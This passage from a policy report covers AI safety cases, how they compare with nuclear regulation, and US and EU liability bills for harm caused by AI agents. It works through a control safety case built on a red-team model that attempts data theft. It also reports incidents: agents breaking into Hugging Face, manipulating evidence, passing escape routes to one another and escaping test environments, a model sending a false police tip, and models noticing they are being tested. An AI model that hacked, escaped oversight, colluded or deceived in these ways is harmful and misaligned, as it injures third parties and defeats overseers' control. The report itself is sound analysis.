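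OpenAI announced on 16 November that outside assessors would work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

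### The argument that an agent will not steal data

Few developers publish a complete safety case, so the reasoning is easier to see in a template. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, outlines a safety case for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company. The case's main claim is that the agent will not send sensitive information out of the company.

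The argument does not assume that the agent is well behaved. It assumes the agent might try to steal data and claims the company's safeguards would stop it. To test this, one team builds a version of the model that deliberately tries to steal data in a copy of the real workplace, while the safeguards try to catch it. The result supports the main claim only if three other things are true:

- The test model is at least as good at stealing as the real agent would be.
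- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The developer is cautious when it predicts real failures from test results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test model makes 500 attempts and succeeds in five, or 1%. To be cautious, the developer doubles this and assumes that 2% of real attempts would succeed. If staff shut the agent down the first time they catch it, the chance that it ever succeeds is about 2%. But if they let it carry on and it tries once a week, the chance that it succeeds at least once in a year is

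1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 65%.

The safety case therefore has to include evidence about the staff as well as the software, as OpenAI's June alert showed.

### What tests cannot show

A test shows only what a model did under certain conditions. OpenAI's earlier tests had not prepared the company for the organised attack its agents made in July. Engineers analysing a reactor can also miss a fault, but they can list most of its parts and work out how each might fail, whereas a trained model has no comparable list of parts.

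A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will act in real use.

Failure rates are the hardest part of the evidence to establish. By the same arithmetic that applied to Sizewell B's shutdown software, 3,000 tests without an escape would make a developer about 95% confident that an agent escapes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten agents would escape if a developer ran 10,000, the number OpenAI used on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞.

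Even this calculation assumes that each agent fails independently. In July, agents left messages for one another, so a way out that one agent found could help hundreds. Nuclear engineers also worry that a shared cause could make two shutdown systems fail together, but agents can spread failures by communicating, which shutdown systems do not do.

Outside checks can find weaknesses in the safeguards themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks from 21 July, and that METR found vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting its working system, but METR had not checked this claim. A nuclear inspector would normally have the power to check such a claim.

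### How this compares with a nuclear plant

| | Nuclear operator | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The operator and, for important steps, the regulator | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Can an outsider refuse in advance? | Yes | No |
| Who reviews the argument | Internal reviewers and government inspectors | Internal reviewers and outside groups that have agreements with OpenAI |
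| When it must be updated | In Britain, before significant changes and in a full review about every ten years | Mostly when OpenAI's own policy requires it |
| Penalty for a deliberate false statement | In the US, up to five years in prison | In California, a civil penalty of up to $1 million |

The most important difference, in the second row, is that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group without having to tell any regulator. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A nuclear company may also overrule its safety committee, but it must then tell the regulator, which can still refuse permission.

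Developers' own promises partly fill the gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. OpenAI's two pauses this year show that a company can act on such a promise, but a company can also rewrite its policy. OpenAI announced in August that it was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, and in the same month dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement may work as well as the old one, but a nuclear operator would have had to satisfy its regulator of that.

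The difference in penalties is smaller than it looks. A jury convicted David Geisen of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant of making false statements to the government, a federal crime that applies to people in any industry. An AI executive who lied to a federal agency about a safety test could go to prison under the same law. Nuclear companies must report far more to the government, so their managers have more occasions to lie and regulators have more chances to catch them.

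### What the law requires so far

Governments in Europe and the United States have started to turn some of these voluntary documents into legal duties.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | From January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main documents | A safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
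| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer that has signed the code must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and what would invalidate the explanation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but developers do not need its approval before release.

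SB 53 requires less. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish, follow, and annually review a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act originally would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's. Lehane (2026) notes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Illinois has also advanced legislation.

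These laws fit the July break-in poorly. The agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. SB 53 covers internal use, but most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Even if none of these occurs, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that the agents' efforts to manipulate evidence qualify. OpenAI could reply that they did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage.

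OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. It applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might evade human oversight. Because the framework covers these internal models only "in some cases", a test like the one in July could go unassessed, whereas a nuclear licence has no similar exception for experiments on a reactor.

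### In front of a jury

A safety case, like a developer's other safety records, could help either side in a negligence trial. It would show why the developer thought the remaining risk was reasonable, but also which dangers the developer knew about.

A company's own safety tests can be used as evidence against it, as they were in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). A Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable, and fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award and criticised Ford for balancing lives against profits.

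A safety case may record the comparison that Judge Hand's formula calls for. An AI developer that records why it rejected an expensive precaution, and what it did instead, is in a much better position than one that records a danger and does nothing. Ford lost because it delayed cheap fixes for a danger it knew about, so a developer has less reason to worry that writing down a 1% chance of a disaster will look callous once the disaster happens.

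OpenAI may face a similar difficulty over what its executives knew. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the company in October. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If a court accepted this, it would be stronger evidence of carelessness than the June alert, because it would show that OpenAI chose to leave the monitors off. It might also support punitive damages.

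A published safety document can also raise the standard a court expects. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car, California's supreme court held that a jury may consider an organisation's own safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. OpenAI has written that it trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors them throughout. If it skipped either precaution and an agent escaped, the victim's lawyer would cite those statements to the jury. Other developers would be affected too, because OpenAI has shown that the precautions are practicable, and Hand held the tug owners liable even though other owners also lacked radios.

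Developers could answer that the precautions cost too much. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is expensive across a large developer's whole operation, but much less so for a single test of hacking agents, where monitoring is most useful.

SB 53 may also strengthen the victim's case. It penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A victim of a catastrophe could rely on that presumption, but Hugging Face probably could not, because SB 53 is aimed at much larger disasters.

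### The dismissal of three researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees to speak frankly with them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak is the first author of the safety case template about stolen data.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor,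 believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

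The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping records of what its staff tell outsiders, particularly when state attorneys general are asking it to preserve documents, and disappearing messages prevent that. But if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI punished staff for doing work it had assigned them. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. Even without an answer, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, as the three researchers said they feared.

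Existing law might not protect AI company staff who take safety concerns to outside evaluators. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who assess catastrophic risks, but only if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators. The nuclear rule, section 50.7, does not clearly protect conversations with a private safety group either. But nuclear engineers have less need to talk to such a group, because they can take the same concerns to a government inspector who understands reactors and has the power to act.

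A simple remedy would be to protect what employees tell an evaluator invited by their company, as long as they follow agreed rules about trade secrets. The protocols OpenAI published in November cover employees' discussions with assessors, but they do not replace a right to sue.

### Should developers have to ask permission?

Some people who have worked on AI safety want the nuclear approach in full. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows more selectively from nuclear power and aviation, and recommends that developers do most of their risk assessment before the final training run, when the assessment is least burdensome. A British nuclear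 operator likewise has to justify its design before pouring concrete. Reviewers will find it much harder to recommend against using a model once the developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it.

Others think the comparison is misleading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same model can write a marketing email or a fraudulent one, and only the context distinguishes them. On this view, a developer cannot show in advance that a model is safe, as a nuclear operator can for a plant it controls. The objection is strong when applied to a chatbot that a billion people use, but weak when applied to July's test, because OpenAI chose the model, the task and the computers.

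In early 2025, Greenblatt argued that companies were unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrived within a few years, partly because they would not slow down enough to do the work. If he is right, voluntary safety cases will tend to be weak, which could be a reason to give someone outside the companies the power to reject them.

OpenAI has called on Congress to set mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that would test models before release. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company also suggested around the start of December that every developer should have to show its safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds. A shared rule would slow every lab,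 whereas a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI didn't specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to prove to pass it. British nuclear inspectors, by comparison, have figures for the risk of death to start from, though they don't rely on those figures alone.

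## Bills and statutes on AI liability in Washington and Brussels

Congress has not passed a law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Since July, members of Congress and campaigners have drafted several. Some would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care, and one might make carelessness a crime. The European Union has a new law on defective products, including software, and it applies from 9 December 2026.

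| Text | Who is liable | Fault | Harm | Who may sue or prosecute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Developers and operators of agents | For developers, lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking they knew or should have known was possible | Damage or loss from hacking | US and state attorneys general, probably victims | Two senators announced it on 1 October |
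| CLAIM Act (US) | Developers | None | Harm to third parties | Third parties | Draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill (US) | Developers of frontier models | None | Catastrophes | Victims and attorneys general | Model text for legislators |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developers, sometimes deployers | Carelessness, or none if the product is defective | Injury, distress, property damage, financial loss | Individuals, US and state attorneys general | Before the Senate since September 2025 |
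| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturers, including software developers | None, but the product must be defective | Injury, damage to private property or data | Individuals | In effect from 9 December |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Whoever was at fault | Set by national law | Set by national law | Individuals and companies | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

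### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he compared agents to other products. He said that if a company recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be responsible. Most of the other Republicans were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

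Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that published reports of the Hugging Face break-in would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But no employee committed the acts they describe, and Ohm accepted that hacking laws can be hard to use when prosecutors must prove intent.

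Ohm thought state tort law was flexible enough to deal with some of these cases, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm still wanted Congress to let people sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and to make both strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths linked to such an attack.

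Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, described an AI model that had guided attackers into a water utility's control network. The hacking law already covers those attackers because they intended to break in, but it is much less useful when no human intended a break-in.

### Why the present hacking law does not fit

That law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to their agents until a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the current Act for such hacks.

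The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that the Act might apply more widely, because it includes an offence of recklessly causing damage, and running a hacking model with its safeguards off could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the defendant must still have intended to enter the computer.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that after several incidents a developer can no longer say it did not know its agents might hack someone. This is a good argument that the next break-in is foreseeable, but a weaker one that the developer will knowingly commit it, since a carmaker that knows some of its cars will hit pedestrians does not knowingly hit any of them.

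### Would the new bill make carelessness a crime?

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. The fullest published account is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It describes separate rules for the operator, who runs the agent, and the developer:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
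- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack.

Both would face civil and criminal liability. The Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class would not be liable under the operators' rule unless he knew his agent would hack the booking system.

The developers' rule is much broader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models hacked real systems, so each knows that its agents can do this. A trial would therefore mostly concern whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence claim. If the bill's final text matches this account, it would make ordinary carelessness a crime whenever an agent's hacking causes damage or loss. The Model Penal Code, by contrast, requires a gross departure from reasonable care even for crimes of negligence.

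The Clean Water Act already makes it a crime to pollute a river negligently, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a worker in Alaska accidentally broke an oil pipeline with a digger, and oil ran into a river. The project's supervisor was at home at the time. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction and six-month prison sentence, ruling that the prosecution had to prove only ordinary negligence.

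Reports differ on how much fault Hawley wants to require. Roll Call wrote that his bill would make AI companies liable for "reckless design", which would require them to have known of the risk. The difference between negligence and recklessness might not matter for OpenAI, because it restarted its tests three days after its agents had crashed an internal system. But it could determine whether Anthropic is liable. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that Anthropic's models got out of test environments that staff had left open to the internet because of a misunderstanding. That may well have been careless, but it was not reckless unless somebody knew about the opening.

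Lawmakers could reasonably let victims sue for carelessness and reserve prosecution for recklessness. A company should pay for harm caused by a staff member's misunderstanding of a network setting, but such a mistake is a weak reason to convict anyone.

The civil half of the bill would do more for Hugging Face, which could claim the cost of its investigation under the hacking law without showing property damage. But the law currently bars victims from suing under it for negligent software design. Unless Congress removed or overrode that bar, developers would rely on it in every case.

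The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general act against developers and operators who attempt to break the hacking law. This power would probably cover few near misses, because an attempt normally requires intent, and a careless developer did not intend its agent to hack anyone.

Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Prosecutors would still have to connect a particular executive to the missing safeguards, which was difficult in the nuclear cases.

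It is a little unclear whether the bill was formally introduced. According to Hawley's press release, reproduced by Targeted News Service, the senators had "announced" it, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

### Paying even after taking care

In October, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not need to argue about monitors or the restart on 7 July. It would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, which OpenAI has admitted, and that the law covers losses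 of that kind.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has written a narrower strict liability bill for legislators to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Their developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

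- at least 100 deaths,
- serious injury to at least 500 people,
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

Because the bill adds up harm over 12 months, it could also cover many small accidents. In a hypothetical case, if one developer's agents broke into 2,000 companies in a year and did $600,000 of property damage to each, the total would be $1.2 billion and the developer would be strictly liable, although no single break-in was a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in alone would fall far below the threshold.

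Any threshold produces some odd results. If a model killed 99 people and did no other serious harm, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, but if it killed 100, none of the families would have to. FLI accepts this because it reserves strict liability for disasters whose losses it thinks no victim could bear. Under the bill, victims of smaller accidents could still bring claims under existing law.

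The FLI bill is stricter than California's section 1714.46, which still lets a developer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The bill would rule out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly. However, a developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years after release.

Deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, and a developer could not shift its liability to customers by contract. Like Trout's insurance proposal, this reverses the channelling in nuclear law.

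FLI's summary lists no requirement for developers to carry insurance. That is a serious weakness in a bill about catastrophes, because victims who win easily in court still collect little if the developer can't pay the damages.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senator Josh Hawley also sponsored an older and broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, which he and Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, introduced in September 2025. According to Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question that state courts have left open.

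Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would let a victim sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The first two are forms of negligence. For a dangerous defect, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

This liability is less strict than it sounds, because a victim who blames the design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If nobody knows how to build a safer agent, showing this may be as hard as naming a missing precaution in a negligence claim.

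The bill softens this in two ways. A victim does not have to describe an alternative if the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court may also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects normally cause, which is similar to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. The bill also counts a model's "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of its design, so a developer could not argue that it never designed its agent to hack.

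Durbin and Hawley's bill covers financial injury and would stop a developer from using contracts to limit its liability unreasonably. Both rules would help PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database. But PocketOS probably could not sue under the bill, because the section on lawsuits mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Durbin and Hawley may have left companies out by mistake, since they refer elsewhere to harm to businesses.

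Hugging Face would have the same problem. It would also have trouble using the rules on defects, which apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, because OpenAI had not released the research model that most of its agents ran on.

The bill deals better with developers that are insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. The victim could sue the deployer instead, and the deployer could try to recover the money from the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. An American business would therefore have a reason to ask who made a model before using it.

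Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also let victims sue over harm they suffered before it became law, according to the sponsors' summary. The criminal part of the Hawley–Murphy bill could not apply to earlier conduct, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

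### What the EU kept and what it dropped

EU regulators can already fine AI companies, for example, according to Axios, for failing to label AI-generated content appropriately. However, these fines go to the government rather than the victim.

Victims will rely more on the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue the importer or the developer's representative in the EU.

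Two features of the directive suit AI well. A developer can remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a developer refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, or the victim shows that the damage came from an obvious malfunction during normal use, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely may be enough.

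A developer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence could matter a great deal for agents, because their developers will often argue that nobody had seen such behaviour before.

The directive protects only individuals, and it excludes purely financial losses and the loss of data used for work. If a household agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but a photographer who lost pictures taken for clients could not. Hugging Face and PocketOS could not claim either, because they are companies and used their data for work. The directive applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service.

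In 2022 the European Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which might have filled part of this gap. It would have left each country's rules on fault in place but made fault easier to prove when AI caused the harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once a victim had proved that a company broke a relevant duty of care, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules.

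The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies that suffer harm from AI therefore still depend on national law. French law generally lets victims recover purely financial losses caused by someone else's fault. German law is more restrictive and mainly protects people's bodies, property and certain other rights.

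### A crime of failing to prevent harm

These proposals have purposes beyond compensation. Darryl Slabe, a researcher at the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, argues that damages move money between two parties but do not publicly condemn what a company did. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing it, and a victim's commercial interests should not decide whether anyone examines the case.

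Slabe borrows from a British law on fraud. When someone acting for a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. For AI, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions.

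This is a negligence offence with part of the burden of proof reversed. British workplace safety law already has a similar rule, which also covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Slabe's offence would not cover these dangers because it requires actual harm. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling on a New York murder law in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), Congress can make a defendant prove a defence as long as the prosecution proves every element of the crime.

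One objection is that a developer could not know in advance which precautions a jury would accept. Slabe says that a responsible AI lab would have little to worry about, but a British bribery case suggests otherwise. Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment company, reported bribes itself after discovering that its managing director had arranged them. It had some controls, including a rule that several people approve payments, but in 2018 a jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery. By then the company had stopped trading and had no money, so the judge imposed no punishment.

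Slabe also expects prosecutions to test a company's safeguards in open court. But large British companies accused of failing to prevent bribery have more often settled with prosecutors than gone to trial. A settlement reveals some facts, but no jury tests them. The offence covers companies that both develop and deploy a system. OpenAI fit that description in July. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had trained the model and Cursor had built the agent, so it is less clear whom the offence would cover.

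Even so, the proposal has an advantage over the Hawley–Murphy bill's reported wording, because a victim or prosecutor may struggle to find out which monitors were running, whereas the company can easily show it.

### Treating the agent's act as the company's own

An American company can already be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, if the employee acts at least partly for the company's benefit. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would extend this rule to AI, so that an AI system's conduct would count as a company's if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The LessWrong post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a similar rule, which would include a test of whether the AI itself had the intent that a crime requires.

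On this view, OpenAI itself hacked Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning, which described an attack with a stolen token, could help prove intent. LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a similar idea, but no court has accepted it.

Slabe has three objections. The company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, so a careful developer could be as guilty as a careless one. An AI has no state of mind, so a court would have to infer one from a pattern of behaviour, which could require a long, expensive investigation. And prosecutors would have to fit the agent's actions to the definition of an existing crime, although those definitions assume a human offender.

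To illustrate the objection about guilt, a commenter on LessWrong wrote that a man whose dog bites someone should pay for the stitches, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. The original poster answered that an agent is more like an employee than a dog, because a short instruction can lead it to do many different things.

Treating an AI agent like an employee may not lead to many prosecutions. Another commenter pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, so OpenAI might not have been charged even if a person had carried out the attack. The poster thought a regular pattern would be different. A prosecutor might find such a pattern here, since OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to California's complaint.

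A human employee who hacked a competitor would at least lose access to the company's computers, so one commenter suggested banning a model that did the same, along with closely related models, until its developer showed that it was safe. But a hospital that depended on the model could then lose it because someone elsewhere had given it strange instructions. A court order restricting the dangerous use would usually be enough.

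### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has generally opposed new rules for AI developers. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were held responsible for what it does. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding".

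Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during a test, the administration took a firmer tone. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays.

Prompt reports would make lawsuits more effective, since a company cannot sue over a break-in it doesn't know about. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego complained that nobody required companies to report rogue models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require incident reports and independent audits.

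Replying to the administration, Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent may do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right when every company involved took reasonable care, and a victim with purely financial losses may recover nothing even from a careless company. Because creators are not yet liable for everything their agents do, Bessent's argument is a reason to change liability law.

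Some senators want to combine liability with a power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

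The senators had published no text by mid-September, and it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of the duty. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the override covered state negligence law, Congress would remove much of the liability that the administration says it relies on.
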